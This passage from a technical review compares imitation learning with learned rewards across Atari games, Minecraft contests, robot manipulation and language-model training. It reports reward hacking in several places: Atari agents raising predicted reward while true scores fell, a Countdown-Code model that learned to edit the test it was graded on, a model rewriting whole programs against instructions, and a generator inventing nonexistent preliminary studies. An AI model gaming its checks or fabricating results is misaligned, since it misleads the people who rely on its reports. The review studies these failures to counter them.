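Reg_π is the learner's total shortfall from the expert under the rewards used in training. Reg_f measures how much better the best fixed reward would have separated the expert from the learner than those rewards did. Standard methods of choosing rewards shrink Reg_f towards 0. The learner then can't do much worse than the expert under the true reward r, because it has nearly matched the expert under rewards chosen to separate the two.

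Their method HyPE trains the policy and its critic, a network that estimates future reward, on a mixture of rollouts and demonstrations. This gives the critic examples of good situations from the start. Another method, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment from both kinds of data. Developers can reset this model to any situation, so the agent can practise in it from situations in the demonstrations, even when the real environment can't be reset.

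| Method | How it uses the demonstrations | What it requires | Bound on the loss, once the rewards are well chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER | Starts some rollouts from them | A simulator that developers can reset to any situation | The smaller of ε₁H² and ε₂H |
| HyPE | Adds them to the policy's training data | Ordinary practice, plus strong assumptions for the bound | Order H² / √M after M steps of the inner loop |
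| HyPER | Fits a model to them and starts practice from them inside it | An environment that a model can predict well | (ε_π + 2√ε_M) · H², with errors ε_π in the policy and ε_M in the model |

Ren and colleagues tested the methods on simulated walking with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions. HyPE and HyPER reached the highest rewards, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER practised for only 150,000 steps in the environment, compared with a million for the methods that didn't learn a model.

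In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze. FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning, and beat it only with resets. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, and it needed about a tenth as much practice as HyPE with resets to reach the same performance.

A project can borrow the central idea without adopting a new method. Many reinforcement-learning programs keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, so developers can add the demonstrations to that buffer. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a program with this change reached 90% of the expert's performance on four simulated tasks after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also has the program use the expert's actual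 next action, instead of the one its unfinished policy would take, when it estimates the future reward from a demonstrated situation.

Another shortcut is to skip learning a separate reward. The algorithm IQ-Learn, for example, learns the value of each action and treats differences between successive values as an implied reward. These values depend on how the environment behaves, so they may be inconsistent if the demonstrations come from cars with different tyres. In Ren and colleagues' walking tests, IQ-Learn trained unstably on some tasks and did worse than cloning on others. The dependence on the environment matters less for language models, because adding a token to the text always has the same effect.

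### When no demonstrator is good enough

The methods so far try to match an expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) asked whether several imperfect demonstrators could reveal a reward even if none of them follows the best policy for it.

Their method needs an estimate of how far each demonstrator can be from the best possible result. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within the limit estimated for them.

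In the example of the three routes, suppose one driver always takes the ring road, and we know it is at most 4 minutes worse than their best option. Comparing it with the main road gives 20 + 4w ≤ 25 + w + 4, so w is at most 3. Another driver with the same tastes always takes the lane, which is at most 8 minutes worse than the best option. Comparing the lane with the main road gives 35 ≤ 25 + w + 8, so w is at least 2. For every value of w from 2 to 3, the best route is the main road, which neither driver took.

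A maximum-entropy fit to the same trips would wrongly infer that the drivers enjoy delays and difficult junctions, because only then would both of their routes be likely and the main road unlikely. Such fits tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so a perfect reward would score 0. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while maximum-entropy IRL's fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so that the 20th was perfect, their method's score fell to 0.002 and maximum-entropy IRL's to 0.330.

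Kim and colleagues also trained a reward for a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the rest. The learned reward scored the right answer higher than a slightly wrong one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance. They did not train a policy with the learned reward, so the experiment tested only the reward itself.

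People running a project rarely know how far their demonstrators are from the best possible result. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, which requires some other way to measure success. A reward that gives everything the same score also satisfies every limit, so they exclude it by choosing the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a known bad policy, such as a language model before fine-tuning. For a village house, the demonstrators' skills would also overlap in messier ways than in these tests.

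### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues call their work on routing for Google Maps the largest published study of IRL in the real world. The road network has about 200 million segments, each treated as a separate situation. The system learned from 110 million trips recorded over two weeks, and its largest reward model has 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for every segment. The final training run took 1.4 years of processor time, spread across many V100 chips.

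They compared it with a hand-tuned system that predicts travel times and adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of car trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in some cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

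*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham, where the old system sent drivers on a long detour because a gate made one road look private. The gate was almost never closed and drivers used the road regularly, so IRL raised the road's reward. The paper also reports improvements for users in live trials.

The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. In the nine cities used for development, the best versions of the four algorithms matched 48.5% to 50.3% of car trips. With the best algorithm, replacing a simple linear reward with the largest model raised the match rate from 45.5% to 50.3%.

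That algorithm also shows how to reduce the inner loop's computation when a planner is available. Maximum-entropy IRL accounts for every possible path to the destination. Barnes and colleagues did this only for the first ten steps away from the driver's route, then assumed that the driver would follow the single best path, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly. Training was 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate. Merging road segments that had only one exit and storing junctions more compactly sped up training by another factor of 2.7.

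A route that matches a driver's trip may not be quite what the driver wanted. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the reward will include some habits that don't reflect people's real preferences. The drivers were also using the app's navigation during these trips, so its earlier suggestions may have influenced their routes.

Google had unusually good conditions for IRL. The demonstrations were a by-product of a service people already used, and a map with a planner replaced trial and error. Someone training an agent to build houses has 778 recordings and no planner, so each change to the reward requires more hours of play.

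## Head-to-head results in games and robotics

Few studies compare imitation and reward learning on the same task with similar resources. Video games make such comparisons easier because their scores show which agent plays best.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues did this in 2018 with nine Atari games, hiding the scores during training as Christiano and colleagues had. Six of the games had also appeared in those earlier tests. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, need so much exploration that an agent rarely plays them well without demonstrations. The researchers compared four set-ups:

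- Imitation alone, with no practice.
- Comparisons alone, much as Christiano and colleagues had used them.
- Both: imitation first, then practice against the reward model.
- Both, with automatic labels: a program also pairs clips of the agent's early play with clips of human play and marks the human clip as better, which takes no extra human time.

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game, and three shorter schedules used half, a quarter and a sixth as many. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons. People working as fast as Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need six to nine hours for the full schedule and about an hour to an hour and a half for the shortest.

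With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat imitation in seven of the nine games. It played better than people in Pong and Enduro. Private Eye is the only loss named in the paper's detailed results, so the number of wins probably depends on how many comparisons the agents received. In that game, training on comparisons badly damaged what the agent had learned from the recordings unless the automatic labels were included.

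Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was hard. Agents with comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically one playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. But in Enduro the demonstrator played rather badly, and the recordings made the agent worse. The automatic labels had a similar weakness in Breakout, where the human players had not learned to send the ball behind the wall.

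Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They measured that time by counting comparisons, which leaves out the time spent playing the demonstrations.

In some runs, contractors made the comparisons instead of the program. Their comparisons worked about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped agents in repetitive behaviour, because the reward model learned to reward heading that way rather than getting there.

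The researchers also trained new agents from scratch on finished reward models, with no further comparisons. This never worked significantly better than the original training, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents found ways to raise the predicted reward while their true scores fell. As in Christiano and colleagues' Pong test, the reward model needed fresh comparisons throughout training.

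The study is good evidence that combining the two kinds of data can be worth the effort. It is weaker evidence about how reward modelling compares with the best imitation, because cloning was already known to do badly on most Atari games.

### Minecraft in 2021: three routes to a similar score

The tasks in the BASALT contests are closer to poorly defined ones, because they had no hidden score and human judges decided the results. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest. Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, penning a pair of animals and building the village house. The TrueSkill rating system turned the judges' choices between pairs of videos into scores, which the organisers adjusted so the average on each task was 0.

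Three teams finished well ahead of the others. The cloning baseline supplied by the organisers averaged −0.21.

KAIROS came first with 0.67, mostly because its waterfalls scored 2.81, while no other team's scored above 0.21. Its agent switched between subtasks according to a hand-written plan. An image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures identified what was in front of the agent. A cloned policy controlled its walking, and scripts handled the steps that the team could not get the agent to learn.

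Team obsidian scored 0.61 using IQ-Learn, the IRL algorithm that learns action values directly. Its agent learned only from the demonstrations and its own practice in the game. It was the best at finding caves (1.07) and second best at animal pens (1.00). The team also gave its network a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall for the photograph.

NotYourRL scored 0.55 and built the best animal pens (1.59). The team planned to repeat Ibarz and colleagues' method but ran out of time to collect human judgements. It used automatic labels instead, which ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement. The team dropped the reward model and submitted an agent trained by imitation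 alone.

High accuracy on held-out labels shows only that a reward model has learned to predict the labels. Here, the model could probably distinguish people from the agent without having learned what makes a good animal pen.

None of the top teams used the ten hours of feedback that the rules allowed, so the contest did not test human comparisons. Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging could have changed the order of the top three. No team made much progress on the house-building task, where every score fell between −0.12 and 0.18.

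The lack of a score also made development harder. Teams struggled to tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard had too few judgements to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Any project on a poorly defined task has this problem, whichever method it uses, so it should set aside some of its judges' time for measuring progress.

### Minecraft in 2022: scripts beat learning

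The next year, teams could start with VPT, a model that could already move around in Minecraft, and more than 600 hours of demonstrations. The new baseline was VPT fine-tuned on those demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The table gives the results Milani and colleagues reported for the main entries.

| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
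| GoUp | Scripts, image detectors and a cloned policy | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from the most similar recording | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Improved cloning | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | IQ-Learn and comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
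| First expert player | – | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Second expert player | – | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

GoUp won by using machine learning only for the parts of the tasks that its members could not script. To build a house, its agent walked around using a fine-tuned VPT policy until a classifier recognised flat ground. A script then tested the ground by moving the agent and checking how the picture changed. Other scripts built pillars, walls and doors, and used straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way. The team labelled about 26,000 images for its detectors, and most of its building scripts would be useless for a different task, but nobody found a better use of people's time for four fixed tasks.

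UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most like its own and copied what the player did next, so UniTeam trained no new policy. The agent searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps (about six seconds of play). The voggite team trained a small policy on VPT's description of each frame and gave extra weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring the water. It also hand-coded what should change after such an action, so that the agent would start climbing down to take its picture.

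KAIROS and KABasalt won research prizes for using comparisons, but both finished just below the cloning baseline. Most of the shortfall came from the animal pen task. Both scored slightly above the baseline on the house task, but 44% of the judgements there were draws, so such small differences mean little.

Comparisons may still help despite this result, because the contest allowed little training or feedback. Entrants had four days of training and ten hours of feedback to split over four tasks. Each task therefore got one day on an NVIDIA K80, a chip that was already eight years old, and two and a half hours of judging. At the speed of the contest's own judges, that is enough time to compare about 25 pairs of full-length house-building videos. Comparing clips of one or two seconds, at four seconds per comparison, would give more than 2,000 answers, but clips that short rarely show whether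 a house suits its village.

The software was also immature. KABasalt's main contribution was getting VPT to work with existing reward-learning libraries, which left less time for the learning itself. Each team entered only one system, so the results can't separate a method's value from its builders' skill. They do show that a team on a small budget could get more from using demonstrations better than from adding a reward model.

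### Later results on the same tasks

Ryu and colleagues tested several of these entries and newer systems in 11 of the contest's worlds, using yes-or-no checks instead of judges. The cloned VPT baseline and KAIROS each found a cave in 27% of the worlds. UniTeam found one in 64%, Ryu and colleagues' own system, Mirror, in 82%, and people in 95%. Mirror also made waterfalls in 36% of the worlds, while the baseline, KAIROS and UniTeam made none.

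Mirror gets its advantage from combining imitation with practice. Its video model predicts what a skilled player would see next. A second network chooses the keys that should produce that view and learns from the result. The video model makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up, so the agent still has guidance after a mistake. The researchers found that the cloned baseline, KAIROS and UniTeam tended to drift into unfamiliar situations on tasks with several steps.

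Recorded key presses improved Mirror's success rates only slightly, to 91% for caves and 45% for waterfalls, which is one more success out of 11 in each case.

Practice alone isn't enough, though. VIPER, an earlier method, infers a reward from demonstrations, as IRL does, by rewarding an agent when a video model of expert play assigns its play a high probability. It failed all four tasks. Factors other than the training method also limit these agents. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) found that the cloned VPT agent had access to too little of its recent past to carry out long plans, a fault that better rewards would not fix.

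GoUp's scripts passed the house check in 91% of the worlds, while every learned system failed it. But the judges in 2022 had rated GoUp's houses far below people's, so the house check, like the waterfall check, misses much of the quality.

### Robots: imitation first, then practice

Robot developers now usually combine these methods. Most start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They fine-tune it on demonstrations, usually recorded while a person steers the robot by remote control, and then improve it with learned rewards, corrections or both. According to *BEE* (2026), they need people for the second stage too because letting a real robot explore freely is far too costly.

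Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, made one of the fairest comparisons. Their robots learned tasks such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard and flipping an object in a pan. The method works as follows:

1. A person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
2. The developers train a classifier to recognise from the camera images whether the task is complete. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
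3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning, and half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations.
4. A person watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The policy learns from these corrections as well.

Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for almost all tasks, and by the end the robots succeeded nearly every time. On average, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate (a relative gain of 101%) of imitation policies that learned from the same number of demonstrations or corrections, and it finished the task 1.8 times as fast. It needed more robot time but no more human data, although someone had to supervise the practice.

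In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used longer and messier tasks: folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots. After fine-tuning it on demonstrations of one task, they let it attempt that task and had people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

A second network then learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If it predicts 100 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, only 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction, so its actions in between were probably good. The training program labelled each action as better or worse than predicted and trained the policy on all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the robot worked, the policy was given the "better" label, so it produced the kind of action that had carried that label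 in training.

This method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour on varied laundry and espresso making, and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and completed 50% more items per hour. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so one round took at most about 17 hours of robot time. Box assembly needed 960 attempts per round, which could take 160 hours at ten minutes each. Output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

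These gains are large, but the fine-tuned model was not given extra demonstrations to match the extra attempts. The experiment therefore shows that practice improves a good imitator, but it doesn't show whether the same hours would be better spent on practice than on more demonstrations. Amin and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned robot often folded a shirt with its collar facing down, a fault that more demonstrations might not have fixed. After 1,200 attempts, with only success labels and no corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

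### Using a reward to choose what to copy

A learned reward can also help when the policy gets no practice. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one to decide which parts of a set of T-shirt folding demonstrations a policy should copy. Annotators divided recordings into stages, such as flattening the shirt, and a reward model learned to estimate from video how much of the job was done. Elapsed time would have been a poor measure of progress, because one person might have the shirt flat after a fifth of the recording and another after four fifths.

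The training program then weighted each short piece of a demonstration by how far it moved the job forward. Pieces with clear progress got full weight, pieces with little progress got less, and pieces that went backwards got none. The policy folded shirts that started flat 83% of the time and shirts that started crumpled 67% of the time, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning.

So some of the apparent limits of imitation are limits of the demonstrations. *Large Reward Models* (2026) supports this, since cloning weighted by a vision-language model's estimates of progress beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four of its real robot tasks. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) gets its reward from the demonstrations by learning to predict how many steps remain, then uses that reward for practice. This needs no annotators, but it assumes that the demonstrators were moving steadily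 towards the goal.

### Corrections against more demonstrations

A project with a cloned policy and a few spare hours may not need a reward. *I3L* (2026) compared spending that time on more demonstrations with spending it on corrections. Both versions started from the same policies, and one received 100 more demonstrations while the other received 100 corrected attempts. The corrections came from four rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary.

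Across eight tasks, corrections raised the average success rate from 25.6% to 93.9%. On the four longest real-world tasks, they added 81 percentage points, 30 more than the extra demonstrations did. Both versions used imitation, so the difference came from where the data was collected. Both had the same budget of attempts, but the hours spent may have differed.

Amin and colleagues note that taking over to correct a policy is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little for subtle qualities such as speed. *BEE* allows for this by measuring how consistently people correct each part of a movement. The policy has to stay close to the human where corrections agree and has more freedom to find its own solution where they vary.

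Better general models may also reduce the time and number of demonstrations that plain imitation needs. In *HOST* (2026), a robot that had seen one video of a person doing a new task did better than the strongest model fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations. Recording those demonstrations and fine-tuning on them took four to five hours per task, while the video took about 29 seconds. The 29 seconds do not include training the general model.

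Most of these robot tasks are better defined than the village house. People can agree on whether an espresso has been served, so a yes-or-no label captures most of what matters. Folding is closer to a matter of taste, and Amin and colleagues had raters judge several aspects of quality before combining them into a single label. Nobody in these studies asked judges which of two acceptable results they preferred, though poorly defined tasks depend on that kind of judgement.

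## Head-to-head results in language tasks

Testing a learned reward on a language model takes computing power but no robot time, so researchers have begun to compare SFT with IRL on the same sets of example answers. In most of these comparisons, people or stronger models supply good answers once, and nobody judges the model's attempts. The researchers test whether it works better to copy the answers or to learn a reward from them.

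### Example answers leave out the reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but example answers rarely include any. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain why this is awkward for SFT. If z is a piece of reasoning, the probability that a model gives answer a to question q is

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q),

where the sum runs over every z the model could write. SFT ought to raise this total, but there are far too many terms to add up. Developers can train the model to answer straight away, or they can find or invent some reasoning for it to copy. IRL gives them another option, which is to reward only the answer and leave reinforcement learning to find reasoning that leads to it.

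Zeng and colleagues show that IRL and SFT are similar in theory. Their version of IRL makes the demonstrations as likely as possible, exactly as SFT does, but also requires the policy to be the best one for some reward. IRL needs an inner loop because of this constraint.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe earlier attempts. In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to distinguish an SFT model's answers from the original model's, then used it to pick the best of several answers, but did not update it as the model changed. Joselowitz and colleagues inferred rewards from models that developers had already trained on human feedback, then used those rewards to fine-tune other models. The newer methods keep retraining the scoring model while the language model learns.

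### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., October 2026) introduced Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). RAL follows the same cycle as GAIL, with language models as both generator and judge, and a KL penalty. The generator, the model in training, writes some reasoning and an answer. The judge reads the question and one answer, either the generator's or a reference answer from the dataset, but never the reasoning. The generator's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the generator's answer is a reference answer. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of 0.

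If the judge becomes too accurate, the program skips some of the judge's updates, because a judge that gave every generated answer a probability near 0 would not show which ones were better.

Bou and colleagues first used three tasks whose answers could be checked exactly, but hid the checks from RAL during training. One task was multiplying four-digit numbers. In another, Countdown-Code, the model had to edit a short Python file so that an expression combined the given numbers to reach a target. In the third, the model had to give a molecule's chemical formula from its SMILES notation, which represents the molecule as a line of text. For example, ethanol is CCO in SMILES, and its formula is C₂H₆O.

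| Task | SFT | RAL, judge the same size as the generator | RAL, best judge | Training on the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| SMILES to formula | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The Countdown-Code figures are average scores, and a readable but wrong submission earns 0.2. If every submission was readable, SFT solved about 31% of the problems and RAL about 85%.

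SFT did very badly on multiplication, but the SFT models had to answer without any reasoning. A small model that has to write an eight-digit product without working it out first will nearly always get it wrong. The test therefore shows that copying bare answers doesn't teach a model to work them out, but it leaves open whether a reward would beat demonstrations that included the working.

The order reverses on the chemistry task, probably because intermediate working matters less there. Most of the atoms are visible in the SMILES string, and the hydrogens follow from simple rules, so a model can learn to go almost directly from string to formula. SFT also gets the right answer to learn from on every example. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the generator produces, and the generator started with lower accuracy here than on the other tasks. When all eight of its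 attempts at a molecule were wrong, the exact check gave them the same score, so the generator had nothing to learn from. RAL's judge could still score a nearly correct formula above one that was far off, which may be why RAL beat the exact check. A more accurate reward might not have closed the gap to SFT, since the exact check is perfectly accurate and did worse than RAL.

RAL beat the exact check by about two percentage points or less on the other two tasks, and it trained for longer. It also used information beyond the reference answers. The judges were pre-trained models that already had some knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry, and the judge's instructions for Countdown-Code included the rules of the puzzle. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions for that task, and a program removed the wrong ones.

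### Grant abstracts, and whether hard to detect means good

The most relevant test for poorly defined tasks used abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter generator to write a plausible abstract from only a proposal's title. They used about 20,000 titles and a 235-billion-parameter judge that learned from the real abstracts.

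Biomedical researchers and PhD students then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract, and tried to pick the generated one. They mistook RAL's abstract for the real one 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 44% for the same model before training, and 37%, 27% and 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Five AI judges mistook RAL's abstracts for real ones 35% of the time, and SFT's 4%. The human test did not include SFT's abstracts.

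RAL's 55% has a margin of error of nine points either way. If the untrained model's margin was similar, the 11-point difference between them could be due to chance. RAL's lead over the commercial models is clearer, but those models had only a prompt, while RAL had trained on thousands of real abstracts.

Oddly, people found the untrained model's abstracts harder to detect than those of three much stronger systems, even though it is a fairly small open model. This is probably because the stronger systems have a recognisable style that the evaluators had learned to spot, rather than because the untrained model was better at science.

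Imitation of this kind can reasonably be treated as quality if nobody can distinguish the generated answers from the references by any property that matters, because the answers must then be as good as the references on average. This condition holds for multiplication, since only the right product matches the reference. It fails for grant abstracts, because the judge sees only the title and the abstract. One of RAL's abstracts, on kidney injury, reports that preliminary studies in mice had shown better results than the leading drug candidate, but no such studies existed. Real abstracts often cite preliminary results, so inventing some makes a generated abstract more convincing and much less useful. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models the actual research results, which would at least let the judge penalise inventions.

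The argument also implies a limit on answer quality, because a perfect judge would mark down an answer that is clearly better than the references and so easy to tell apart from them.

A separate experiment tested what happens if the judge doesn't learn. The generator had to write any plausible research abstract. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the generator's prompt didn't say so. In one run, a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told the field and compared each generated abstract with a real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic.

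A frozen judge that reads one pair at a time cannot detect that the previous hundred abstracts were also about oysters. If the judge keeps training, it learns to treat oysters as a sign of generated text, and abstracts about them earn less reward. In the run where a 14-billion-parameter judge kept training, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied at the end as at the start. The two runs also used different judge models and reward formats, so freezing may not be the only cause of the difference. Motwani and colleagues' frozen judge did better on fiction, perhaps because their rubric kept changing.

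### RARO: comparing each answer with the expert's

Cai and colleagues had published a similar method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), in November 2025. RARO trains one model as both policy and judge. The policy reasons and then answers. The judge is given the policy's answer and an expert's, reasons about them, and either picks which one is the expert's or outputs a tie. The judge gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, the policy gets 1 when the judge picks wrongly, and each gets a smaller reward for a tie.

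The judge compares answers in pairs and can declare a tie so that the reward stays steady at the end of training. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a judge that sees one answer at a time can do no better than chance at telling them apart, so its reward becomes random.

| Method | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath, general mathematics (7 billion) | Poems that beat the expert's (7 billion) |
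|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT on answers with added reasoning | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training on the exact check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

For the third row, the original model wrote an explanation for each expert answer, and SFT trained on both. This helped in mathematics but did a lot of harm in Countdown, where the original model could hardly solve a problem and its explanations were presumably poor. Adding model-written explanations is therefore not a reliable way to improve SFT.

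Poetry is the only one of the three tasks without a verifier, and RARO beat SFT on it by a wide margin. But GPT-5 did all the evaluation, and three quarters of RARO's poems did not beat the expert's. Training was also less stable than in mathematics, as the rewards of the policy and the judge oscillated.

RARO's advantage over SFT depends on implementation details. With a smaller model on DeepMath, RARO scored 41.3% and SFT 35.7%. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of past answers that the judge trains on, RARO's score fell to 35.4%. The policy had begun to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, because a judge trained only on recent answers forgets older ones.

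A trained judge is also useful after training. The same small model's score rose from 41.3% to 53.6% when it wrote 16 answers to each problem and the judge chose between them in a knockout tournament.

### PARED: when a small sample favours the reward

Wiliński and colleagues tested how many demonstrations a project needs before SFT becomes the better choice. Their method, PARED, uses a much simpler reward. It describes each answer with eight numbers: its length, its shares of five topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A classifier learns which combinations are typical of the demonstrations, and its output becomes the reward. The classifier is small enough for developers to read its weights.

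The task was to answer requests in a way that suited either an adult or a child. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations used to train Qwen2.5-3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
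| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | – | 82.0% |

PARED outperformed SFT with few demonstrations but did worse with many. This fits the idea that learning from eight numbers takes less data than learning from whole answers, but that the numbers leave out things SFT can pick up. However, PARED's lead with 500 demonstrations came entirely from the adult audience (68.2% against 46.9%). For children, SFT was ahead by 68.6% to 60.8%.

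A bigger reservation is that PARED gets information from outside the demonstrations. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another model, Gemma 3 27B. When Wiliński and colleagues ignored the demonstrations and trained the original model on the average of those two scores, it won 72.4% of comparisons, which is as good as PARED with 4,000 demonstrations. PARED's advantage with 500 demonstrations may therefore come more from Gemma's scores than from efficient use of the examples.

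The demonstrations clearly mattered to the reward after SFT. Training an SFT model on Gemma's scores alone reduced its win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, while PARED raised it to 85.8%. Gemma's scores rewarded helpfulness, and the demonstrations showed how much of it to aim for, along with everything else.

The crossover between 500 and 4,000 demonstrations is not a general rule either. When the researchers removed length from the features, PARED alone won 84.6% with 4,000 demonstrations, more than SFT. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED alone won 71.7%, SFT 56.1%, and the two in sequence 66.6%. When the classifier was frozen after SFT instead of retrained, the model learned to write answers more than twice as long and won only 58.1%.

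### VARL: a judge for what the tests miss

Some tasks are only partly poorly defined. A program can test whether a bug fix works, for instance, but not whether a colleague would be glad to receive it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two kinds of information in a method called VARL. The reward is

R = V · D,

where V is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the judge's probability that a person wrote it. A fix that fails the tests earns nothing, however natural it looks. Among the fixes that pass, the more human ones earn more.

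The bug-fixing data contained 22,000 human repairs to Python programs. The SFT model made small edits like a person's, but they often didn't work. The model trained on the tests alone produced working code by rewriting whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests did, and kept the edits small.

For short stories, an AI judge provided V by comparing each story with one written by a person. A different model judged the results, and by its verdicts VARL increased the share of stories that beat the human one from 2% to 22%. Training on the AI judge alone did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. VARL's second judge discourages this monotony, as RAL's judge discouraged oysters. It read only a short description of each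 story, because a judge given the full text relied mostly on length.

Damani and colleagues also used Countdown-Code, but in a version where the model could cheat by editing the test. Training with the test as the only reward taught it to cheat, and the cheating rate stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat.

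Damani and colleagues also tried the judge without the tests, a method much like RAL, and accuracy barely improved. They suggest this is because the demonstrations show small edits directly but correctness only implicitly. Yet Bou and colleagues got a large improvement on Countdown-Code from a judge alone. Longer training is a likely reason. Damani and colleagues went through their 15,000 examples once, in about 117 steps. RAL's best run overtook the exact check after about 4,000 steps of 64 prompts, or 17 passes through a dataset of the same size. RAL also used a judge far larger than its generator. Models seem able to learn correctness from examples, but slowly.

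### Checklists against copying a stronger model

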